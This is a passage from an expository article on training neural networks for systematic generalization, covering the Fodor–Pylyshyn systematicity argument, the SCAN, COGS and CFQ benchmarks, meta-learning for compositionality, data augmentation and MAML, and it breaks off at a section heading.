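# Meta-learning and continual learning as ways to train language models for systematic generalization

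## What systematic generalization is and how it is tested

Systematic generalization is the ability to correctly handle new combinations of parts learned separately. For example, a person who has just learned the verb "dax" can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice" because they already know "twice" from phrases like "walk twice". Neural networks have often failed to do this. Researchers have proposed two ways of training them to do better: meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks that each require new combinations, and continual learning, in which it learns the parts one after another.

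Systematic generalization is easy to confuse with systematicity and productivity. Systematicity is the property of minds by which anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". Productivity is the ability to handle expressions that are longer or more deeply nested than any seen in training. The difference matters in practice because a network can place new words in old sentence frames almost perfectly and still fail when a sentence is one clause longer. A primitive is a basic part with its own meaning, such as a word for one action or one colour. An interpretation grammar is the set of rules that turns a string of words into its output string.

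### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The word "systematicity" entered this debate through a 1980s dispute over connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units joined by adjustable weights. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against the programme by observing that human abilities come in linked sets. For example, no native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English by memorizing an enormous phrase book might know only one of the two, because any page can be learned without the others. Vocabulary, unlike grammar, does work this way, since a person can know "cat" and have no idea what a "deciduous conifer" is.

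Fodor and Pylyshyn believed the same was true of thought, even in animals. They were willing to bet that nobody would find a species that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

A symbolic system, which builds its representations out of separate reusable pieces, easily explains all this. Suppose a mind forms sentences from a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase, and can fill those slots with "John", "the girl" and "loves". It can then form four sentences, including "John loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give the example "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". A symbolic system stores this as I(a, b, c), which requires having the relation I and the terms a, b and c as separate pieces, so it can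 also form I(b, a, c). Goodale and Mascarenhas say this holds "by default", which is a fair qualification. A symbolic system could be built so that only Ann ever introduces people, but this would take an additional rule, which would need to be justified.

A connectionist network can have such gaps without being designed to have them. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's account, the node for "John loves the girl" has no parts, whatever its label, so its presence gives no reason to expect a node for "the girl loves John". Similarly, a network could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". If minds were networks of this kind, they wrote, "gaps in cognitive competence should proliferate arbitrarily", but they don't.

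The case rests on systematicity because that argument requires only facts about short sentences that anyone can check. Linguists had long made a similar case from productivity, but the older argument assumes that people could in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists did not accept this assumption, pointing to hard-to-follow sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved".

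A modeller can wire in both nodes, but Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a theory must also say what mechanism makes every mind systematic. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, present Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge as a dilemma. Either networks fail to behave systematically, or they succeed by implementing a symbolic system, in which case they add nothing to the theory of the mind. Russin and colleagues also describe David Chalmers's 1993 objection that the argument relies on features all networks share, so it would prove even networks that implement symbolic systems unsystematic, though everyone in the dispute agreed that such networks are possible. This is a good objection to the claim that networks cannot be systematic, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that nothing in a plain network guarantees systematicity. Researchers still disagree over whether newer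 networks have met the challenge.

### SCAN

Benchmarks can test only the behavioural half of the dilemma. They split a set of examples so that every part in the test set also occurs in the training set, but certain combinations occur only in the test set. A learner that stored its training examples in a lookup table would score zero. The usual measure is exact-match accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct in every symbol. The control is a random split of the same examples.

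*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known benchmark of this kind. The learner translates commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. "Opposite" makes the agent turn twice before acting, and "around" makes it act after each of four turns, so "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP four times over. When "after" joins two commands, the second is carried out first. SCAN's thirteen words form 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct translation into a sequence drawn from six actions.

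They trained pairs of recurrent networks. One network reads the command word by word into a list of numbers, and the other writes out the actions one at a time. They ran each of 180 configurations five times. A year later Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, took the configuration that had done best overall and tested it on further splits they devised. The table gives the best average score on each split in these two papers.

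| Split | What the training set lacks | A test command | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random fifth of all commands | jump opposite right after walk around right thrice | 99.8% |
| Length | every command that needs more than 22 actions | jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice | 20.8% |
| Add jump | every command with "jump", except "jump" alone | jump twice | 1.2% |
| Around right | "around right" after any verb | walk around right | 2.46% |
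| Opposite right | "opposite right" after any verb | jump opposite right | 47.62% |

The "add jump" test poses the same problem as the dax example. The network was trained on "jump" alone in about a tenth of all trials, and on combinations such as "walk twice" and "run twice", yet it could not carry out "jump twice". When Lake and Baroni withheld combinations of "turn left" instead, accuracy was about 90%, probably because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left". JUMP appeared only on its own. The network's representation of "run" was close to that of "look" (a similarity of 0.73, where 1 means the same direction), while the nearest neighbour of "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. In effect, the network did not represent "jump" as the same kind of verb. Adding composed "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy gradually, to 38.3%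 with 8 different commands and 88.4% with 32.

Loula and colleagues pointed out that this failure may have more to do with placing a new word quickly than with combining words, so they withheld "around right", where both words are thoroughly familiar. The network had practised "jump around left", "walk right" and thousands of similar commands, but it still scored 2.46%. When they withheld only "jump around right" and kept the phrase with other verbs, it scored 98.43%. Examples with just one other verb brought it almost to that level, though it needed hundreds of them to reach its peak. So the network could carry a practised pattern over to another verb, but it could not work the pattern out from "around" and "right". Its errors look odd. It correctly carried out "jump right after walk around right" but turned left at one of the four corners when given "walk around right" alone. It scored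 higher on "opposite right", which needs three actions rather than the eight for "around right", and this suggests that length adds to the difficulty.

Lake and Baroni found that giving their best network the correct output length raised its score on the length split from 20.8% to 60.2%, so much of the failure, but not all, came from stopping too early. To check whether the weakness was limited to a toy language, they also trained a network to translate English into French, with "I am daxy" repeated a thousand times in the training data. The network then correctly translated only one of eight simple variants, such as "you are daxy". For "tired", which had appeared in 80 constructions, it translated all eight variants correctly.

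Other kinds of network did somewhat better or no better. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a survey and test suite, *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), 

relates that convolutional networks, which read a command through sliding windows of words, beat the recurrent ones on SCAN, though their errors followed no pattern that would betray a learned rule. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) disputes that SCAN necessarily tests strong generalization at all.

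### COGS

SCAN covers a tiny corner of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to real sentences. The learner translates an English sentence into a logical form, a formula that spells out who did what to whom. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes:

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

Each number is the position of a word in the sentence, counting from zero, and the asterisk marks "the". The formula describes a cake, a hedgehog, and an eating event with the hedgehog as agent and the cake as theme (the thing acted on).

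The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps, and the generalization set has 1,000 examples for each of 21 types of gap. Eighteen of the types are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure but the combination is absent from training. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, and the test uses it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three types are structural, meaning that the sentence structure is new. In one, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects in training but modify subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). Of the other two, one nests clauses and the other nests phrases like "in the bottle on the table", both 3 to 12 levels deep, while the training examples nest them at most two levels deep.

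Kim and Linzen trained two recurrent networks and a transformer, the design behind today's language models, which lets every position in a sentence draw directly on every other. All three scored 96–99% on new sentences of the familiar kind. On the generalization set, the transformer averaged 35% and the recurrent networks 32% and 16%, and scores varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Nearly all the correct answers were on lexical cases. Structural accuracy was at or close to zero, even at the three to five levels of nesting that people can follow. Training on a hundred examples of each critical word instead of one raised the lexical scores, but making the transformer five times larger did not improve its results.

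These scores are an imperfect measure of how well a network combines meanings. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical types as learning to fill fixed templates, which makes them easier than the structural types by design. In Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), a plain transformer with ordinary training got about 94% of the lexical items right. The zeros on the structural types also need caution. *ReCOGS* (2023) traces large effects on the scores to incidental details of how COGS writes its formulas, so a network may lose points over notation. Wrong position numbers explain little of the failure on deep nesting, though. Kim and Linzen found that only 0.5% of those errors had the right structure and wrong numbers, while in 90.3% the network ended its answer too soon.

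### CFQ

In SCAN and COGS, the designers choose by hand which combinations to withhold from training. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced that choice with a measurement. Their dataset, CFQ, pairs 239,357 English questions with queries in the database language SPARQL. A program generated all of them from a known set of rules. The individual rules are the atoms, and the ways rules combine within an example are the compounds. If the training set has "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" contains only old atoms but a new compound.

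A good split keeps the atoms equally common on both sides and makes the compounds as different as possible. To measure this, Keysers and colleagues take the share p of each item in the training set and its share q in the test set, and add up over all items:

C = Σ p^α · q^(1−α)

The divergence is 1 − C. It is 0 when the two sets have identical shares and 1 when they have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which weights the two sets equally. For compounds, α is 0.1, so whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often it does. For example, a compound with a 10% share of the test set and a 1% share of the training set contributes 0.08 to the sum when α is 0.1, but only 0.03 when α is 0.5. It would contribute 0.1 if its training share were also 10%.

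The hardest splits made by Keysers and colleagues keep atom divergence at or below 0.02 and raise compound divergence to about 0.7. A recurrent network and two kinds of transformer all scored above 97% on random splits but between 14.9% and 18.9% on the hard ones. Their typical mistake was to drop part of the question, such as the word "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?" When Keysers and colleagues split SCAN the same way, scores fell to between 1.1% and 6.1%. Between the extremes, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose, and compound divergence predicted accuracy far better than example length did. This steady decline fits a learner that relies on resemblance to its training data, because accuracy should barely have changed if the learner had extracted the rules.

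These older scores come from networks that were small by present standards, and those tested on SCAN and COGS were trained only on the benchmark's own training data. The benchmarks are still in use. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) uses SCAN and COGS, and *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) uses all three.

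### Two ways of training

Meta-learning means training over many tasks so that the learner gets better at learning new ones. It uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learner learns one small task, and in the outer loop, the training procedure adjusts the learner according to how well it did. Each small task is called an episode and has its own hidden grammar. The learner receives study examples, which are input-output pairs, and then a query, which is an input it must produce the output for. An episode might show that "dax" means RED, "wif" means GREEN and "dax fep" means RED RED RED, and then ask for "wif fep". The same words mean something else in the next episode, so memorizing their meanings does not help.

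The inner loop can use in-weight or in-context learning. In in-weight learning, the network changes its weights through gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In in-context learning, the weights stay fixed and the network uses examples in its input to solve the task. Lake and Baroni's 2023 method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), uses in-context learning, with a transformer that reads the study examples and the query as one long input. MLC brought errors on SCAN's "add jump", "around right" and "opposite right" splits below 1%, but it failed on the length split and on the structural types of COGS.

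Continual learning means training on a sequence of tasks without free access to the data from earlier ones. Its persistent problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task changes weights that an earlier task relied on, and the model loses the earlier skill. A common remedy is replay, which mixes a few stored examples from earlier tasks into later training.

Both proposals respond to the same fault in ordinary supervised learning, which rewards a network only for fitting the distribution of its training data. In the "add jump" training set, "jump" never combines with other words. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that a network that treats "jump" as a word that stands alone has therefore learned something true of the training data. No training example will correct it. In their 2017 paper, Lake and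 Baroni suggested exposing the network to many learning environments with similar rules and rewarding it for success in new ones, so that it benefits from finding the shared rules. People learn in conditions closer to this. They keep meeting new words, which they must soon use in sentences they have never heard, without losing the words they already know.

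## Training on episodes whose answers must be read from context

In ordinary training on SCAN, "walk" always means WALK, so a network can store that pairing in its weights. Episodic training changes the pairing from one episode to the next, so the network has to get the meaning from the study examples.

### A recurrent network with a memory

Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, applied this idea to SCAN. The network is a recurrent pair like those in the first SCAN tests, with a memory between its reading half and its writing half. The memory holds the study examples. For each one, such as "run twice" with RUN RUN, an encoder compresses the input into a list of 200 numbers, the key, and another encoder compresses the output into 200 numbers, the value. The network then reads the query word by word and compares the vector q for each word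 with every key k:

M = Σ aᵢ vᵢ, with weights aᵢ = softmax(q·kᵢ / √200)

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A query word whose vector resembles the key for "jump" therefore retrieves mostly the value for JUMP. The decoder generates the actions from these retrieved values and the query's own word vectors.

Lake trained the network on 10,000 episodes of 20 study examples and 20 queries, adjusting the weights once per episode. For the "add jump" test, each episode reassigned SCAN's four verbs to its four actions at random, while "twice", "around" and the other words kept their meanings. Of the 24 possible pairings of verbs and actions, Lake withheld the correct one and trained on the other 23. At test time the weights stayed fixed and the memory held only four examples, each verb alone with its true action. The network carried out 99.95% of the "jump" commands correctly.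 The same network without the memory, trained in the ordinary way, carried out only 0.03% correctly.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because training could include "jump twice" with the answer JUMP JUMP. Lake drew the training commands from all of SCAN, including those with "jump", and in five of the 23 pairings "jump" keeps its own action while other verbs exchange actions. A second experiment removed this possibility by adding 20 invented verbs and 20 invented actions, drawing four of each for every episode, and never pairing "jump" with JUMP. Accuracy was still 98.71%.

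During training, the network also had to reproduce the outputs of the study examples, which were already in its memory. Without this exercise, accuracy in the first experiment fell to 5.43%. The network typically learned the words with fixed meanings, such as "twice", but never learned to look up the verbs. With 24 verbs, it reached 99.48% without the exercise, because it could no longer reduce its errors much unless it used the memory.

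The same design can teach a network to infer a word's meaning by elimination. In another of Lake's experiments, each episode had four invented words and four colours, but the study examples gave the colours of only three words. The queries also used the fourth word. The network matched it with the remaining colour and answered every query correctly, though it had not practised those pairings. Children make a similar inference, which psychologists call mutual exclusivity, when they hear an unfamiliar word and pick the object they have no name for.

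For the "around right" test, Lake shuffled the meanings of the directions, added two more directions, and never gave "right" its proper meaning in training. The network scored 99.96%, compared with 0.0% after ordinary training. For the length split, Lake trained the network on study examples with fewer than 12 actions and queries with 12 to 22, but it got only 16.64% of the longer test commands right, compared with 7.71% after ordinary training.

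In the episodes for "add jump" and "around right", SCAN's grammar stays the same. "Twice" always doubles and "after" always reverses the order, so the weights can hold the rules while the memory supplies only the meanings of the verbs or directions. In *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020) instead trained on episodes from a meta-grammar, a program that generates random grammars, with 4 to 9 primitives and 3 to 7 function rules. The meaning of a word like "twice" could therefore change from one episode to the next. After this training, Lake's network solved less than 1% of every SCAN test, including 0.51% of "add jump".

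Their own system did far better. It read 100 SCAN training examples, wrote a grammar as explicit rules, checked the rules against the examples, and tried again if they did not fit. It scored 100% on all four splits, including the length split, because a correct rule works for a command of any length. Without this search, it never scored above 15%. The designers had built their meta-grammar so that it could produce SCAN's true grammar, so the system did not have to invent new kinds of rule. Even so, the comparison suggests that Lake's 99.95% measures how well a network fits new verbs into a grammar it has already learned.

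### Meta-learning for compositionality, step by step

MLC drops the separate memory and uses a standard transformer. Its main task, which Lake and Baroni also gave to people, is to translate strings of invented words into rows of coloured circles.

Training starts with the grammars. A meta-grammar builds each one from eight possible words and six possible colours. It pairs four words with four colours at random, then turns three more words into functions. For each function it decides whether there are one or two arguments. The function's name follows a single argument or stands between two. Each argument may be a single word, written u, or a string of any length, written x. The function's output is a random arrangement of its arguments. One example from Lake and Baroni is:

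`u1 lug x1 → [x1] [u1] [x1] [u1] [u1]`

The brackets mean "interpret this part by the same rules". If u1 is RED and x1 is GREEN, the output is GREEN RED GREEN RED RED. The last rule is the same in every grammar and interprets the remaining words from left to right.

The program then produces strings of up to eight words, each paired with an output of up to eight colours. Fourteen of these pairs become study examples and ten become queries. Most of this training material is simple. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026), Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues found that 60.0% of the function rules arrange just two elements and only 6.4% arrange five or more, while 76.5% of the queries apply at most one function.

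MLC joins each query to all fourteen study examples in one long input, with one separator between examples and a different one between each example's words and its colours. The encoder reads the whole string at once, and the decoder writes the colours one at a time. Each has three layers, and the whole network has about 1.4 million adjustable weights. In the replication by Willkomm and colleagues, a network a quarter as wide answered 22.1% of new queries correctly, against 93.4% at the standard width. Doubling the standard width added about two percentage points.

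The training signal is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the N output symbols in a batch:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yₜ | earlier symbols, query, study examples)

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct symbol yₜ. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Lake and Baroni trained the network on 100,000 episodes, passing through them fifty times in batches of 25. The loss has no term for rules, and the network receives only the study examples and the correct answers to the queries, not the grammars.

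Like Lake's earlier method, MLC adds a copying task, in which every study input also appears as a query whose answer is already in the context. When Willkomm and colleagues removed this task, accuracy fell from 95% to 69% on new queries and from 100% to 72% on the study examples. In *Compositional-ARC* (2025), which applies MLC to puzzles about shapes on a grid, removing it lowered accuracy from 86.73% to 69.05%. Copying probably trains the network to find the relevant example, which it must do before it can interpret a query.

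At test time the weights are frozen, and the network has only the study examples in its input from which to work out a grammar that Lake and Baroni kept out of training. Over ten runs with different random factors, they report an average of 92.9% on this task, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. The best run got everything right. These runs used the main version of MLC, in which a fifth of the training answers imitate typical human mistakes so that the network resembles people. A version trained only on correct answers averaged 93.6%.

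Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that "meta-learning" is the wrong name for this procedure. In gradient-based meta-learning (see the next section), the network adjusts its weights within each task. MLC puts each task into a single input and trains on those inputs as an ordinary network trains on sentences, so they consider it a kind of pretraining. Lake and Baroni call it meta-learning because the task changes with every episode. With frozen weights, the network cannot add to its fixed list of words and colours, so the "new" word in a test episode is always an old symbol with a new meaning. Lake and Baroni suggest adding a mechanism to let the network copy unfamiliar symbols from the study examples into its answer.

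### One episode worked by hand

The test grammar has four primitives. "Dax" is RED, "wif" is GREEN, "lug" is BLUE, and "zup" has a fourth colour, which this example takes to be YELLOW. The other rules are:

`u1 fep → [u1] [u1] [u1]`

`u1 blicket u2 → [u1] [u2] [u1]`

`x1 kiki x2 → [x2] [x1]`

`u1 x1 → [u1] [x1]`

The word "fep" repeats a colour three times, "blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. The string "wif blicket dax kiki lug" combines the last two.

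1. "Fep" does not occur in the string. "Blicket" needs exactly one word on each side, but three words follow it, so its rule does not fit the whole string. "Kiki" accepts strings of any length. It takes "wif blicket dax" as x1 and "lug" as x2, and the string becomes [lug] [wif blicket dax].
2. [lug] is a single primitive and gives BLUE.
3. In [wif blicket dax], "blicket" now has one word on each side. It gives [wif] [dax] [wif], which is GREEN RED GREEN.

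The answer is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. The left-to-right rule also fits at the first step, since the string begins with a single word, but it comes last in the list, and the first rule that fits always applies.

A learner who took "dax kiki lug" as the right-hand argument of "blicket" would answer GREEN BLUE RED GREEN. The study examples rule out this reading. They consist of the four single words, two examples of each function, and four strings that combine two functions. The combined strings show that "kiki" acts on everything to its left and right.

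"Zup" has the same role as "jump" in SCAN, because it appears among the study examples only by itself. One test string, "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep", becomes [dax fep] [zup blicket wif] by the same steps, and then RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW. That answer has six colours, and no study example has more than four. A learner therefore has to use a new word inside a function, pass the result to another function, and write a longer answer than it has seen in the episode.

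### Shuffled words on SCAN and COGS

For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni again shuffled word meanings. Each SCAN episode takes ten study examples and two queries from the split's training set, and one query repeats a study example. One random shuffle relabels the six words "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right", and another relabels the six actions. If the shuffles turn "walk" into "jump" and WALK into LOOK, the training pair "walk twice" → WALK WALK becomes "jump twice" → LOOK LOOK. The network thus practises "jump" inside longer commands, where it never appears in the original training set. "Twice", "after" and similar words keep their meanings. Lake and Baroni left one episode in twenty unshuffled because a perfectly balanced association between words and actions can slow training.

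At test time the words have their ordinary meanings. The network receives ten examples from the training set with each test command, and in the "add jump" test, one of the ten is always "jump" paired with JUMP.

COGS has a larger vocabulary, so Lake and Baroni shuffle word meanings within classes, which include 406 common nouns, 103 proper nouns and two groups of verbs. They choose the eight study examples so that each word with a shuffled meaning appears at least once. Occasionally they also swap a common noun for a proper noun and remove its article. The procedure therefore requires knowing which words behave alike, but not which logical symbol each English word maps to. Lake and Baroni think a learner could plausibly find such classes from the contexts in which words occur, but their network did not have to.

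The inputs are also long. Joining eight COGS examples to a query could produce an input of about 1,500 symbols, and the computation needed to compare every position with every other grows with the square of the length. Lake and Baroni instead join the query to each study example separately, encode these short strings one by one, label each with the number of its example, and pass them all to the decoder.

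The table gives the share of wrong answers, averaged over five runs, for MLC and for the same transformer trained in the ordinary way without study examples.

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random split | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| SCAN, add jump | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, around right | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, opposite right | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, familiar kinds of sentence | 0.12% | 0.34% |
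| COGS, 18 lexical types | 6.08% | 0.87% |

MLC does slightly worse than the ordinary transformer on the familiar material but much better on the three SCAN splits. Its absolute gain on COGS is much smaller because the ordinary transformer already does well there.

MLC got every answer wrong on SCAN's length split and on the three structural types of COGS. It did worse on length than Lake's recurrent network, which had practised answering long queries from short examples. Shuffling words cannot provide such practice, since "walk twice" and "jump twice" have the same length and structure.

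### The condition that Lake and Baroni set

In Lake and Baroni's view, meta-learning succeeds when a new episode resembles the practised ones, even if the query differs from that episode's study examples. It does not prepare a standard network for kinds of episodes that the network has not practised. On the "add jump" split, the query "jump twice" differs from every study example that contains "jump", but the network has practised many episodes that require the same step. On the length split, the test commands require more than 22 actions, and no practised episode has an answer that long.

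This also explains why MLC could give longer answers in the coloured-circle task. The network's sampled answers were correct 77.8% of the time on queries longer than any study example, because random grammars often produce such queries. Lake and Baroni conclude that the right practice can promote productivity too.

Lake and Baroni also tested whether the network could learn rules it had not practised. They found 26 function rules that no training episode had used, and built 130 episodes around them. In one episode, a function turned two words into the pattern [u2] [u2] [u2] [u1] [u2] [u2] [u1] [u2]. Their three best networks answered more than 99% of the queries correctly. But each query applied a single function to single words, and the new rules followed the same meta-grammar as the training rules. A learner could answer by copying the pattern from a study example and replacing its colours.

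The 200 grammars Lake and Baroni used to check the network during training are a similarly easy test. Willkomm and colleagues ignored the particular words and colours and found that 178 of the grammars use a combination of three function rules that also occurs in training. Another 21 recombine familiar rules, and only one contains a rule form absent from training. A score of about 95% on these grammars shows that the network handles new assignments of words to familiar rules, but it is little evidence that the network handles new rules.

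The condition has a weakness as an explanation because Lake and Baroni give no measure of how closely a test episode resembles the training episodes. Without one, researchers could label an episode familiar or unfamiliar after the fact, depending on whether the network solved it. Later studies have therefore varied one property of the episodes at a time to find which changes the network can handle.

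### Varied data without episodes

MLC might succeed on SCAN because its shuffled episodes contain "jump" in many combinations, while ordinary training includes "jump" only by itself. That variety could help even without study examples in the input, so the success may not depend on learning to learn.

Lake had tested a version of this idea by training the recurrent network in the ordinary way on the 20 invented verbs as well as SCAN's own. It reached only 12.26% on "add jump", against 98.71% for the episodic method with the same verbs. Later work with ordinary training did not confirm the clear advantage for episodes that this result suggested.

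Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, added verbs such as "swim" and "clap" that follow the same grammar as "walk" to SCAN's training set. They removed other examples so that the set did not grow. "Jump" still occurred only by itself in training, and the test set did not change. As they added verbs, the accuracy of both a transformer and a recurrent network rose steadily until it was nearly perfect. With enough verbs, about 2,000 training examples were sufficient, less than a fifth of the original set.

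The reason seems to lie in how the network represents words. With three example verbs, the vector for "jump" is far from those of the other verbs, much as in Lake and Baroni's first SCAN tests. With many example verbs, the vector is closer to the others, and the network treats "jump" as one more verb. The extra verbs help only if they appear in several combinations. When Patel and colleagues gave most of them only one combined example each, the networks again struggled to generalize. The method also works for several new words at once. With 100 example verbs and ten verbs shown only alone, their best transformer scored 94.5% on combinations involving those ten.

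This helps explain why ordinary training does so much better on the lexical types of COGS than on SCAN's "add jump". SCAN has three other verbs to support its one isolated word. According to Patel and colleagues, COGS has three isolated words, supported by 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 proper nouns. When they removed supporting words from the COGS training data while keeping its size fixed, accuracy fell.

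*Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality* (2022) presents a method that adds words automatically by copying each verb under a new name, so that "run" and RUN also yield "run0" and RUN0. Adding fifteen such words raised an ordinary transformer's accuracy on "add jump" from 3.49% to 63.65%, and two copies per word raised COGS accuracy from 76.14% to 80.07%. In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) applied much more of the same kind of augmentation. They also used GeoQuery, a collection of human-written questions paired with formal queries. They trained all their models for the same number of steps.

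| Training set | SCAN, add jump | SCAN, around right | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.49% | 19.86% | 42.37% |
| 2-fold augmentation | 77.37% | 73.02% | 45.92% |
| 20-fold augmentation | 99.68% | 99.38% | 47.85% |
| 200-fold augmentation | 99.93% | 99.01% | 45.70% |

With augmented data, an ordinary transformer comes within a percentage point of MLC on both SCAN splits. The gain on GeoQuery is small, which suggests that unfamiliar words are only one of the difficulties in real questions.

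Zhou and colleagues proposed two explanations and tested both. First, more distinct words make it harder to memorize every answer separately, while the rule stays about as hard to learn. When they kept the training set at its 2-fold size but used the vocabulary of the 20-fold set, accuracy on "around right" rose from 73.02% to 96.09%. Second, similar examples recur less often in a larger training set. When they arranged training on the original GeoQuery data so that examples recurred frequently, accuracy dropped from 42.37% to 24.84%.

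It is unclear why Lake's ordinary network gained so little from its 20 extra verbs. Lake's network was recurrent and kept the settings of an earlier study. Patel and colleagues tuned their networks for each experiment, used up to 100 verbs, and found that larger networks overfit when there are few verbs. Results with few verbs also varied widely between runs. Any of these factors could explain the small gain.

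Some kinds of augmentation come close to revealing the answer. GECA automatically makes new training examples by swapping fragments that occur in similar contexts, and Nye and colleagues list it at 87% on "add jump" and 82% on "around right". Patel and colleagues object that GECA puts "jump" into combinations in the training set, so the test no longer involves a word that the network has seen only alone. Performance also depends on the action that the word stands for. When they changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK in both training and test data, an ordinary transformer was nearly perfect. The word "jump" still appeared only once, but WALK was already familiar from many combinations.

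A similar worry applies to MLC's shuffled episodes, which put both "jump" and JUMP into combinations. If the two shuffles are independent, as the description implies, they will even pair "jump" with JUMP in about one episode in six. The network still has to read the meaning of "jump" from the study examples, because the pairing keeps changing and the weights cannot rely on it. But success on "add jump" shows less about how a learner handles words it has never used in combination.

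Changing the network can also solve the split without meta-learning. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) adds a learned word-by-word translation table to a recurrent network, and most versions reached 99% on "add jump" in at least one run. In *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), gradient-based meta-learning and GECA gave comparable gains on versions of SCAN split by compound divergence. Combining them did better than either alone, which suggests that they help in partly different ways.

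Episodic training does let a model pick up a whole new vocabulary without changing any weights, which varied data alone does not. As a control on the coloured-circle task, Lake and Baroni trained the same transformer directly on the 14 study examples. It answered none of the ten queries correctly in any of ten runs, even though they chose its weights by their loss on the test queries. Pretraining it on all of MLC's episodes, but without study examples in the input, did not raise its accuracy. This lack of improvement follows partly from the setup, since a network that cannot see an episode's examples has no information about what its words mean.

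An experiment by Patel and colleagues falls between the two approaches. They trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then trained it further on the original SCAN data, which shows three verbs in longer commands and "jump" only by itself. The network generalized very poorly when the further training updated every weight, but was nearly perfect on "add jump" when it updated only the word vectors and the output layer. The first round of training had taught the rules, and the further training seems to have overwritten them unless the weights that held them were frozen.

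Varied data also helps models generalize to longer sequences, where MLC failed completely. Zhou and colleagues built a version of SCAN that allows any number of "and" and "after" in a command, trained transformers on commands up to a certain length, and tested them on commands up to twice as long. Accuracy rose from around 15% with training commands of at most 62 symbols to over 80% with training commands of up to 250. The original SCAN can't be used for this training because its commands contain at most one "and" or "after".

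## Training for generalization through simulated gradient steps

MLC keeps a network's weights frozen when the network is given a new grammar. An older kind of meta-learning updates the weights within every task, and trains the network so that a small update is enough to learn it. Researchers have also used this method's central technique, a simulated gradient step, to improve ordinary training on SCAN and COGS.

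### How MAML works

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, the best-known method of this kind. It works with any model that learns by gradient descent. MAML trains the model's starting weights so that a few gradient steps on a few examples of a new task lead to good results on other examples of that task.

Each training task supplies study examples and queries. In the inner step, the procedure copies the current weights θ and moves the copy a short way in the direction that lowers its loss on the study examples:

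θ′ = θ − α ∇L_study(θ)

Here ∇L_study is the gradient of that loss and α sets the size of the step. The outer step computes the adjusted copy's loss on the queries, L_query(θ′), and changes the original weights θ to lower it. The procedure then discards the copy and moves on to the next task.

An invented example with a single weight θ shows how MAML differs from training on all tasks at once. Suppose the step size is 0.1, the loss is 5θ² on task A and (θ − 10)² on task B, and study examples and queries give the same loss. The best weight is 0 for A and 10 for B. Ordinary training on both tasks settles at about 1.67, which minimizes the sum of the two losses. From there, one step on A reaches 0, but one step on B reaches only 3.33 and leaves a loss of about 44. MAML settles at 10, where B needs no learning and one step solves A, because the gradient of A's loss is 100 and the step therefore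 lowers the weight by 10, to 0. The loss on A before the step is 500, but MAML minimizes only the loss after it.

The outer step takes a lot of computation because it must account for how a change in θ affects θ′. In task B, raising θ by 1 raises θ′ by only 0.8. Calculating this effect requires second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes with the weights. First-order MAML takes less computation because it treats θ′ as if it changed by the same amount as θ.

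### Trying out an update during ordinary training

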